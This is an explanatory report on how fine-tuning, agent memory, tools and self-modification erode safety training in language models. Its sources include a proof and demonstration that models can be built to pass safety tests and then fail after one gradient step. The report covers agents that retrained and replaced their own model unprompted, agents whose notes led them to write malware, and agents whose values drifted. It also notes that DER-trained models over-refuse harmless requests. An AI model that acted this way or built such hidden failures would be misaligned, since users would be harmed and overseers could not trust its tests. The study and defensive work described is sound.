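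The customer may have good reasons to refuse outside testing. A law firm cannot show its clients' files to an outside tester, and even access to the model alone may reveal too much, because a model that has learned the files can be made to repeat them. Harvey's *Your Preferences, Committed to Memory* shows how strict such customers are about their data. It assures users that their stored preferences, "like all workspace content", never train AI models. Engram's published experiment on legal work used an invented firm, which is consistent with this strictness. A product that trained on a real firm's client matters would need that firm to agree to different terms.

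Some failures also have no general test. Law firms often have to keep lawyers on one case from seeing the files of another. A search system can check permissions each time it opens a document. Once the same adapter has been trained on both cases, permission checks can't separate what it learned from each, and the model may reveal one client's position to the other client's lawyer. To test for this, the evaluator has to know the confidential information already, both to ask about it and to recognise it in the answer.

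An evaluator could use Engram's synthetic law firm to test for leaks, because the evaluator can know every secret in an invented firm. The evaluator would train an adapter on the firm's files, question the model as lawyers with different permissions, and count the leaks. The result would be evidence about Engram's training procedure, but a real firm's adapter would still need its own test. The only people allowed to run that test might be the firm's own staff, who are seldom trained to evaluate AI and have an interest in a good result.

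## Safety training lost without an attacker

When a law firm trains a model on its contracts, the model can become more willing to help someone build a weapon, even if nobody intends it and the data contains nothing harmful. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will still refuse harmful requests after an update just because nobody tried to remove its refusals.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

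Refusals depend on the same weights as a model's other abilities, so a gradient step that improves another task can disturb them. Harmless training data also typically contains only requests that the model fulfils. Each step therefore makes cooperative answers a little more likely, and there are no examples of refusal to offset this.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both models for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then made 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training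 on Dolly, a similar collection, instead raised the shares to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

In every case shown, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals in other categories, so an average over all categories would understate the change in these four. Larger gradient steps and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, so the outcome depends on the operator's training settings as well as on the data.

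Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The new training may overwrite the safety training, which would be catastrophic forgetting, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training a model to be helpful makes it less cautious. The cause matters for repair, because a model that has forgotten how to refuse needs to learn it again, while a model whose tendency to refuse has been outweighed should recover quickly.

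### Perfect test scores before the update

Guo, Chen and colleagues studied the same loss in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They trained the models on only 100 Alpaca examples, which took 25 gradient steps at their settings. Before that, they gave some copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version of Llama 3.1 fulfilled.

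| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before the update | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Both versions with extra safety training scored perfectly before the update, but one of them then scored worst of the three in every later column. The released model scored worst before the update and best after LoRA training on 100 examples. Nobody had built these models to fail after an update. A customer could not have used the initial test results to tell which model was more likely to keep its refusals, and could have been misled by them.

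LoRA protected safety training well at first, but much less after 5,000 examples. By then, the released model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen only from 68.6% to 65.3%, while the share of harmful requests it fulfilled had risen sevenfold. An operator who tested only the model's abilities would have seen little wrong. Qwen2.5 stayed safer under LoRA, fulfilling 9.1% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples, but training all its weights on 100 examples raised its rate from 7.3% to 63.6%. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, with steps two and a half times as large as those Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2, so gentler training might do less damage.

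Their evidence suggests that the training mostly outweighed the refusals rather than erasing them. They converted the network's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words that open a refusal with those of words that open a cooperative answer. In the damaged model, the refusal score still climbed from layer to layer, but the cooperative score climbed earlier and higher. Forcing each answer to begin with "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra examples. The apology result is weaker evidence than the layer scores, since most language models tend to follow an apology with a refusal.

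Guo and colleagues also locate the damage in the network's last layers, but their evidence for this is less convincing. They copied the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal's lead over cooperation. But the next word depends almost entirely on that state, so copying it would transfer most of the difference wherever the damage began. They also measured how sensitive the refusals were to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. If p is the probability of refusing, the gradient they used to measure sensitivity grows roughly with 1 − p. It therefore rises whenever refusals become less likely, so the increase may be a result of the loss rather than its cause.

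Screening the data helps only partly. When Guo and colleagues trained the released Llama 3.1 on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it still fulfilled 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples. Another selection method gave 66.7%, and it did worse than random selection on the version with the most safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a score for how far an update moves the model in the directions to which its safety is most sensitive. An operator can calculate this score before any harmful behaviour appears. When training changed all the weights, the score separated the more dangerous datasets from the safer ones. However, every dataset made the model somewhat more harmful, so some risk remains even when the score is low.

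Ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful share back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. But the model had also scored 0% before the update that undid its safety training, so the new 0% doesn't show that the repair will survive another update. An operator who relies on this repair has to repeat both the repair and the test after every update.

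### Methods against forgetting

It would be better to prevent the loss during training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as an old task that a model must remember while it learns a new one, and tried six methods from research on continual learning. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 prompts, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. They then used LoRA to teach it to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge whether film reviews are positive (SST2), or write Python code.

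The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled after each kind of training, averaged over three sets of requests. The score on the new task is in brackets.

| Method | How it protects earlier learning | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
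| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both rounds of training | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
| LwF | Keeps internal states close to the old model's | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | Alters steps that would weaken stored refusals | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| DER | Replays stored requests with the old model's outputs | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
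| Refresh | Replays stored refusals and adds an unlearning step | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |

Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics did about ten times as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews. An evaluator who tested the update procedure only on film reviews would have judged it fairly safe. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the film-review task requires only a one-word verdict, so training on it may do little to change how the model writes longer answers.

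EWC is meant to preserve safety by holding the weights most important for it in place, but the model apparently needed some of those weights for programming, and its programming score fell by more than half. The three methods that kept examples of refusals and used them during training preserved safety much better.

Alssum and colleagues consider DER, short for dark experience replay, the best overall. It works as follows:

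1. Before the update, the provider picks a small set of harmful requests with their refusals. For the mathematics task, this was 250 requests, or 5% as many as the new examples.
2. The provider runs the safe model on them and stores its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.
3. During training, the program draws examples from both the customer's data and this store.
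4. It measures the error on the customer's task, adds a penalty for any difference between the model's current logits and the stored ones, and takes a gradient step that reduces the total.

The total is

L(θ) = E[CE(f_θ(x), y)] + λ E[‖f_θ(x′) − z‖²]

where the first average is over the customer's examples x with correct answers y, and the second is over the stored requests x′ with old logits z. CE is the ordinary error in predicting the answer, f_θ(x) is the model's current logits, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts.

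Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 6 and "Sure" a score of 1 at the start of an answer. If these were the only choices, it would refuse 99.3% of the time. After some training on mathematics, the scores are 4 and 3, so "Sorry" is still ahead but its probability has dropped to 73%. The penalty is (4 − 6)² + (3 − 1)² = 8, so the next training step pushes both scores back towards their old values. DER can therefore correct the drift while refusal is still the most likely answer.

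When the training data was harmless, DER was not clearly better than A-GEM, which kept the model almost as safe and reduced its skill at the new tasks less. DER was clearly better when 10% of the data was harmful. The model then fulfilled 1.7% to 5.9% of harmful requests with DER, 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM, and 77% to 87% with ordinary fine-tuning. With 30% harmful data, the rate with DER was still only 4.8% on the mathematics task. Alssum and colleagues also report good results with DER for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, which fulfilled 7.1% and 4.0% of harmful requests, but only for mathematics and apparently with the same 10% of harmful data. All three models are small by current standards.

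With DER, the model learned slightly less. It solved 22.0% of 500 mathematics problems instead of 24.8%, or 14 fewer. It also solved three fewer of the 164 coding problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DER needs little storage. Llama 2 scores 32,000 possible tokens at each position, so storing the scores for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would take about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per score. When some of the data was harmful, 50 stored examples worked nearly as well as 250.

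A more serious drawback is that DER models refused too many harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, they refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused about 1%. Some of this caution may come from the original model, which DER is designed to imitate. LwF refused only 1.4% to 3.0% of such requests, but its safety collapsed when the harmful share of the data reached 20%. On each of the three tasks, its safety figures are identical for clean data and 10% harmful data, which looks like a copying error.

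DER makes a test of θ₀ more useful because it trains the updated model to match the tested model's logits on stored examples. A company that updates repeatedly should keep using the logits from θ₀. If it recorded new ones after each update, small errors could accumulate, much as Cursor's tests could miss small losses if each version were compared only with the last. Alssum and colleagues tried only one update after the safety training, so they do not show how DER would perform over hundreds. DER also protects only the behaviour in the stored examples. Storing refusals does not protect a model's honesty or its care with confidential files, and it does not stop the model from acquiring a dangerous skill.

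Chan has tested a different approach to forgetting, based on the hypothesis that a model can make more targeted changes to its weights if it can work out its current task from the context.

### Four ways an agent can change

Replay assumes that someone runs the training and can add safety data to it. Agents that improve themselves may choose their own tasks and produce their own data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for cases in which such an agent changes in unintended and harmful ways. They describe an agent as a combination A of a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow, which is the order of steps it follows. After each task, an update rule f produces the next version:

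A_{i+1} = f(A_i, τ_i, r_i)

where τ_i is the record of what the agent did on task i and r_i is the feedback. Only the model contains weights, so an agent can change through the other three parts while its weights stay frozen.

Shao and colleagues tested published systems before and after self-training. One of them, Absolute-Zero, invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from a program that checks the answers. All the models became less safe, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in a 200-step training run that the team tested every ten steps. Another system, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes coding agents that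 retrained and replaced the model they ran on during routine maintenance tasks, without being told to.

A round of safety training after Absolute-Zero's self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, whereas Guo and colleagues repaired such losses easily. One possible explanation is that this model had less to recover because it started as a base model, without the post-training that normally teaches refusals. For the same reason, its decline is not a reliable measure of how much safety training a finished assistant would lose.

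Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and wrote notes on strategies for later use. The researchers then sent it 160 requests for malware. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4% of them. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%. The weights were identical in both tests. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%.

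They also tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving the models a written history of past cases and customer ratings before each new case. In one, the history taught a medical agent that reassurance earns good feedback, and it advised a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models made choices that harmed users or the business in more than 60% of cases, but made no such choices without the history. The team wrote the histories to encourage these choices, so the 60% shows that models are susceptible but doesn't measure how often the problem would arise in practice.

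In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served customers for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became much worse, so measuring the rate of decline up to round 50 would not have predicted the change. Before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. The test was small, but it suggests that safety can also fail suddenly.

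The tool experiments tested eight models for security flaws, giving each 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive, and the second gave it a chance to reuse the tool on an archive that an attacker might have tampered with. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate test, agents had to decide whether to turn popular software projects into tools after the researchers had hidden malicious code in them. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of 371 samples. When instructed to consider safety, it rejected 69%. These figures have no earlier baseline, so they show a weakness in self-built toolsets rather than a loss of safety over time. Reuse makes this weakness more serious because one insecure tool can affect many later tasks.

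In the workflow study, a program searched for better ways to combine calls to Qwen2.5-72B on harmless programming problems. After 20 rounds, the search produced a workflow that writes three answers and selects one. A reviewer who read this workflow would have found nothing suspicious in it, but refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favored detailed solutions, so if one answer only simulated contacting an attacker's server and another actually contacted it, the workflow returned the working malware.

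### The objection from notes and tools

These results seem to undermine the idea that an old test stays reliable as long as the weights are frozen. If a few coding notes can cut refusals by 45 points, a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Evaluators already accept assistants that keep notes and acquire tools, so demanding much more of a model that learns through its weights may seem inconsistent.

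*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts by Subramani and colleagues, counts any lasting change during use as continual learning, whether it affects the weights, the context, a memory bank, the tools or the program that runs the agent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, by the same group, distinguishes these changes by two properties. A change is bounded if it can move the agent only so far from the version that was tested, and legible if people can read it. The danger is greatest when changes are neither bounded nor legible. Both properties come in degrees, and it also matters whether many copies of the agent share what they learn.

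The coding notes fit this account fairly well. An operator who deletes them gets back an agent that refuses 99.4% of malware requests, and an investigator can remove one note at a time to find the cause. Nobody can do the same with a lesson spread across billions of weights. But someone who reads the notes can't necessarily predict their effects. They came from ordinary software work, so a reader might well have approved them. Operators therefore still have to test the agent with its notes in place.

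Weight changes can also be limited or undone. A system that resets after each answer returns to its tested version every time, and a company can delete a LoRA addition. But Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent whose personality and experience are stored in a few text files could copy itself by copying them, without having to steal any weights. So a customer should ask how far the agent can move from its tested version, and whether anyone can find and undo the change responsible for a problem, rather than assume that changes stored as text are safe.

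Agents limited to text could also lose out to agents that change their weights, because current models cope badly with large amounts of new and closely connected material in their context. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Subramani and colleagues quote, compares the hardest kind of learning to humanity's invention of one field of knowledge after another. He doubts that language models can do this, but thinks that if they can, it will require changing the weights. Subramani and colleagues consider it plausible, though they are unsure how likely, that companies will keep their least bounded agents mostly inside the company and release tested snapshots to the public, unless open-source competitors or regulators push them to do otherwise. In that case, a test before release would still apply to the models the public uses, but not to those the company's own staff use.

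### Months of memory

Even readable memories are hard to test if they take months to form. Subramani and colleagues, drawing on an argument by the safety researcher Alex Mallen, say that a tester can fill a memory bank with as much invented text as a real agent would accumulate, but cannot easily reproduce how real memories form. In real use, an early success changes what the agent tries next, which changes how people respond, and so on for months. Invented memories may match the real ones in size and subject but lack these chains of cause and effect.

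In the customer service simulation, the outcome depended on one refund and the rating that followed. A tester who supplied 50 rounds of plausible conversations would have found the agent safe, and one who supplied 60 might have too if none of the invented customers requested that refund.

Subramani and colleagues see three options for evaluators. They can build artificial memories, which makes each audit take more resources. They can test the real agent at intervals, which is also resource-intensive. Or they can test a fresh agent and hope that the results carry over. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that testing a fresh agent will be good enough when an agent's changes are bounded and stored as text. The 45-point drop in refusals is evidence against this, because it happened with text notes after only three rounds of work.

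Developers sometimes filter dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data, and a test before release may then confirm that the model lacks it. Learning after release weakens this protection, because an agent that learns in use could acquire the missing knowledge later. Fine-tuning services can at least scan a whole dataset before they train on it, whereas an attacker could feed an agent harmful material one innocent-looking piece at a time.

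### How an agent's goals might change

Safety training is meant to instil more than refusals. Subramani and colleagues describe three ways an agent's goals could also change. These are mostly arguments about future systems, not reports of experiments.

One argument is that work rewards the wrong habits. The paper compares an agent to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation because they work in sales. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. An agent that learned from many such jobs might become more deceptive in general. Of the three arguments, this one has the most support from the misevolution experiments, in which agents adopted harmful habits from good ratings.

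Agents might also change their goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the authors cite, uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to see its various values as examples of one simpler and broader value. Some people go through this when they begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. Several things could prompt an agent to do the same:

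- Its goals may conflict, as when an honest answer would cause harm, and it may settle the matter by ranking one above the others.
- Its developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude invites the model to examine its values and find out whether it endorses them.
- It may face situations in which human preferences are unclear, so that it has to reason about what people would want.
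- It may change its mind about what exists. A model that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness is an illusion.

Current chatbots can reflect too, but their conclusions are usually lost when the conversation ends. An agent that learns could keep them, so a single line of reasoning might affect everything it does afterwards. Researchers disagree about what would trigger this process. An agent could think carefully about how to do a job without ever asking whether the job is worth doing. A change of values might also be an improvement, as when people extend moral concern to animals.

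Finally, if many copies of a model share a memory bank or weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can spread to the rest. Mallen argues that some goals would spread better than others, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on that desire, while a copy that only wants to finish its task does not. As a weak precedent, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that let other people call up the same persona. With a shared memory, a goal could spread without a human passing it on.

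The three could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass it on. Each step is uncertain, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one step. But a test before release could not detect the sequence, because none of the steps would have happened yet.

### Possible benefits for safety

Continual learning could also make AI safer. If an agent keeps its memories as text, people can inspect what it has learned as well as what it does. Subramani and colleagues think that even some memories stored as numbers might be easier to interpret than the rest of a network. They give Cartridges as an example because each one corresponds to a known document. An auditor would then know what a Cartridge was trained on, though not exactly what it retained.

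An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, provided it is honest. Today's models often lose their earlier reasoning or part of the conversation, so they may lack the information to explain a mistake. Another proposed benefit is the automation of AI safety research.

Faster correction is the benefit with the most experimental support. When an agent behaves badly in a situation its developers did not foresee, they could retrain it at once instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples to restore refusals in a damaged model. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values equally well. A correction is also just another update, so the next batch of harmless training data could undo it.

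## A proof that answers alone cannot show how a model will respond to training

Guo and colleagues' two versions of Llama 3.1 both had perfect safety scores, but after the same harmless training, one lost more of its refusals than the other. A more thorough test might have told them apart beforehand. But in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond differently to the same training.

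### Two networks with the same answers

A network with only two weights is enough to show the principle. It computes

f(x) = w₂w₁x

In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The weights multiply to 1 in both models, so each model returns its input unchanged.

We now train each model for one gradient step of size 0.01 on a single example, with input x = 1 and correct answer y = 2, using the error ½(f − y)². Both models output 1, so they are wrong by the same amount. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the two models change by different amounts.

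| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Slope w₂w₁ before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for w₁ and w₂ | −1 and −1 | −0.1 and −10 |
| w₁ and w₂ after the step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Slope after the step | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

Model B learned the whole lesson in one step, and model A learned 2% of it. On this example, a step of size η raises the slope by

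η(w₁² + w₂²) + η²w₁w₂

The sum of the squares is 2 for model A and about 100 for model B. Someone who can only ask questions learns the product of the weights, which does not determine the sum of their squares.

*Position* (2024), a paper on what a theory of language models has to explain, pointed out that models computing the same function can behave differently during fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues later turned this observation into a proof about safety tests.

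### Aligned now, and aligned after an update

Let O be a set of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y is an answer the model must not give to it. A model with weights θ is aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

The set of forbidden answers can be infinite, so it can include every possible wording of instructions for building a bomb. The definition covers only these answers, so a useless model that refuses everything would satisfy it.

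Let V be a dataset on which someone will update the model. The model is robust on V if it is still aligned after one gradient step of any size α:

f_θ₊(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O and every α ≥ 0, where θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

A step of size zero changes nothing, so a robust model must already be aligned before training. Bakman and colleagues require only a single step as a minimal standard. Fine-tuning takes many steps, so a model that fails after one is a poor candidate for fine-tuning.

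Suppose the two-weight models must never answer 5 or more when x = 3. Before training, both answer 3, so both are aligned. After the training step above, model A answers about 3.06 and model B about 6.00, so only model B breaks the rule.

The words "any size" make the definition very strict. With a step of 0.3, model A would answer 5.07, so by this definition it isn't robust either. An operator would care only about the step sizes they actually use. The result still holds, because the proof also works for one fixed step size.

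### No number of questions is enough

The main theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, apart from some degenerate cases. It has two parts:

- A model can be aligned without being robust on V.
- No black-box test, even with an unlimited number of questions, can certify that a model is robust on V.

V can be entirely harmless and have nothing to do with the forbidden answers. The proof constructs a second model with the same answers as a robust one:

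1. Start with a network that is robust on V, and approximate it as closely as desired with a standard network that ends in a linear layer. Write that layer as the product of two grids of weights, W₂W₁, with h hidden units between them.
2. Choose an invertible h-by-h grid G. Replace W₂ with W₂G and W₁ with G⁻¹W₁. Since GG⁻¹ cancels, the product is still W₂W₁, and every answer stays the same. In the two-weight network, h is 1, and G = 0.1 turns model A into model B.
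3. Take one gradient step on V. The size and direction of the change now depend on G.
4. Pick any forbidden pair (x₀, τ) and adjust G until the updated model answers x₀ with exactly τ. Bakman and colleagues show that the answer varies continuously with G and can reach any number, so a suitable G always exists.

In the two-weight example, model B learned what the training example taught, only faster. With two or more hidden units, the choice of G can also reverse the direction of the change, so a training step on harmless data can move the answer to an unrelated question up or down to any chosen value.

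The formal version requires the model to make some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero and nothing changes. The features that the network computes from the training data and from the forbidden question must also overlap at least partly. The proof further assumes that the output is a single number, the error is the squared error, and the step changes only the last two layers. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other error functions, but they prove it only for squared error.

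The proof fixes V, the step size and the forbidden answer before finding a G to suit them. So for each dataset there is a model that one training step on that dataset would corrupt, but the theorem does not produce a single model that every dataset would corrupt. An operator would be harder to target this way if nobody could predict its training data.

### How much misbehaviour can stay hidden

To measure the amount of misbehaviour, Bakman and colleagues count the forbidden pairs that a model actually produces:

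H(f_θ) = number of pairs (x, y) in O with f_θ(x) = y

An aligned model has H = 0. Bakman and colleagues' other theorem concerns H after one gradient step. In a short summary, they state that a single update can produce any chosen set of up to h − 1 forbidden answers. The hidden total can therefore grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, h, even if the model scored perfectly before the update.

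Spare weights make this possible. A linear layer that turns 4,096 features into one number needs only 4,096 weights. The same layer written as two grids of weights, with 4,096 hidden units between them, has about 16.8 million, and almost all of them can vary without changing any answer. One training step could then produce up to 4,095 forbidden answers. Raising this number further would take more features as well as more hidden units, because the updated layers still compute a linear function of the features, and a linear function of 4,096 features cannot take arbitrary values at more than 4,096 inputs.

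Bakman and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about three billion weights, using LoRA additions of width 2, 4, 8 and 16. They measured how many random strings, each made up of a 16-token prompt and a 10-token reply, the model could hide. A string counted as hidden if the model gave the reply a probability of at most 10% before a training step on harmless data and at least 90% afterwards. The maximum number of hidden strings rose roughly in proportion to the width of the addition.

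The abstract describes this as evidence that hidden misbehaviour increases with model scale. But the experiment varied the number of trainable weights added to one model and did not compare small models with large ones. It is therefore good evidence about the effect of spare weights, but only indirect evidence about the effect of model scale.

### Language models built to fail

The proof shows that such models exist but gives no practical way to turn a language model into one. Bakman and colleagues therefore built versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to pass ordinary tests but fail after an update. They trained these versions and the original models for one gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues had used.

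The experiments tested three kinds of behaviour. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, Aegis2.0 and HarmfulQA, and Llama Guard, an automatic judge, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The honesty score was the share of correct answers on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The privacy test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, including some facts that a model is supposed to have forgotten. The table gives percentages before and after the step.

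| Test | Llama, original | Llama, built to fail | Mistral, original | Mistral, built to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 97.5 → 97.3 | 95.4 → 8.5 | 85.2 → 80.9 | 94.8 → 4.4 |
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 97.0 → 97.0 | 92.9 → 54.3 | 96.0 → 95.4 | 95.4 → 54.2 |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 96.6 → 96.5 | 94.7 → 42.7 | 97.4 → 96.4 | 97.5 → 46.0 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 58.8 → 58.2 | 54.9 → 6.2 | 63.5 → 67.2 | 61.4 → 12.6 |
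| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 49.0 → 48.8 | 46.9 → 13.4 | 42.0 → 41.1 | 38.5 → 19.0 |
| Private facts revealed, TOFU | 0 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 0 → 100 |

Before the step, a customer comparing the two versions of Mistral could easily have preferred the one built to fail. It gave more safe answers on AdvBench than the original and revealed none of the private facts, while the original revealed an eighth of them.

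After the step, these versions still answered questions about real authors and world facts almost as well as before, so the privacy failures were not a side effect of general damage. The honesty results are harder to interpret, because a fall in accuracy could mean that a model is lying or that it no longer knows the answer. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a LessWrong post by one of the authors, gives examples that look more like lying. Before the update, the model responded to a request for a fact by describing the 38-minute war between Britain and Zanzibar in 1896. Afterwards, it replied that the Earth is a giant purple planet, and that someone with five apples who gives away two has seven left.

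Unlike the models in the proof, these language models do not match the originals exactly. Their scores differ from the originals' by a few points before the update, so a sufficiently thorough set of questions might expose them. Bakman and colleagues concede this but reply that a builder who knows the benchmark can make the model behave well on every item in it, which is a fair answer for public benchmarks. A secret test with new questions would have a better chance of exposing such a model, though a tester with no original to compare against would have little reason to find a score of 95% suspicious.

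### Updates the builders had not planned for

Bakman and colleagues built the models around one sample of Alpaca and one step size. They also tried different updates, because an actual customer would use other data.

After a step on other Alpaca examples, the altered Llama gave safe answers to 9.4% of AdvBench prompts and the altered Mistral to 23.2%. A step on Dolly, a similar collection, affected refusals almost as much, but Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA hardly fell and Mistral revealed only 17.5% of the private facts. After a step on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Llama gave safe answers to 92.3% of the prompts and Mistral to 85.3%, and neither revealed any private facts.

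An evaluator who ran a trial update on mathematics would therefore have found little wrong. But this exception depended on the step size. Bakman and colleagues also built versions for a step ten times as large and had GPT-4o-mini grade their answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). In these versions, one step on mathematics raised the average grade on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85 for Llama and from 1.12 to 4.27 for Mistral.

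Very small steps were harder to exploit. When Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would fail after a step one tenth as large as in the main experiment, the models safely answered only about half of the AdvBench prompts before any update, so an ordinary test would have caught them.

Further training on harmless data restored only a small part of the lost safety. The altered Llama gave 95.4% safe answers on AdvBench at the start, 2.3% after two steps on the original Alpaca sample, and 18.5% after 200 steps.

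### Does this arise in ordinary training?

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether harmless training would produce a model this fragile. According to the LessWrong post, this is unlikely. Harmless fine-tuning often causes milder losses of safety, even in models that nobody designed to fail. The immediate risk is to people who download an open model from a source they have no reason to trust and then train it. A company that trained its own model from the start has less cause for concern.

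Transformers resemble models A and B in that they contain many pairs of grids that can trade scale as w₁ and w₂ do. In attention, for example, multiplying the query grid by 10 and dividing the key grid by 10 leaves every answer unchanged. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), Bum Jun Kim of the University of Tokyo proves that no standard training rule, used with the same learning rate on both, keeps two models that differ only by such a rescaling equivalent.

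That includes Adam, the usual choice for language models, though Adam reduces the difference. On its first step, it moves every weight by the same amount. With a step of 0.01, model A's slope would again rise to 1.02, but model B's would rise to only 1.10, instead of 2.00. Kim fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, alongside a rescaled copy that began with the same answers. After 200 updates, their top choices for the next token differed at 7.3% of positions, though this difference has nothing to do with safety.

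Ordinary training produces some imbalance of this kind. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined eight public models and found that the paired grids differed in size by a factor of about 1.4 at most. In Pythia 410M, another open model, query and key grids in the deeper layers differed by a factor of up to about six. In a two-weight network with slope 1, a factor of six would make the response to a plain gradient step about three times as strong as in model A. Model B, with a factor of 100, responds 50 times as strongly. The imbalances from ordinary training are also accidental, so there is no reason to expect them to steer the model towards a particular forbidden answer. This supports the view that the extreme case is unlikely unless someone builds it, at least for this mechanism.

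### What testers can learn from the weights

The theorem applies to a tester who only asks questions, and only before the update. But a tester who first makes a trial update on a copy of the model and then questions the copy can tell model A from model B after a single step. Testing a system with test-time training switched on already works this way.

The theorem also does not rule out inspecting the weights or the gradients. In the two-weight example, the gradient has a length of about 1.4 for model A and 10 for model B, so computing it shows which model will change more. Bakman and colleagues call for evaluation methods that use such information, but they did not test whether any existing method would have caught the models they built.

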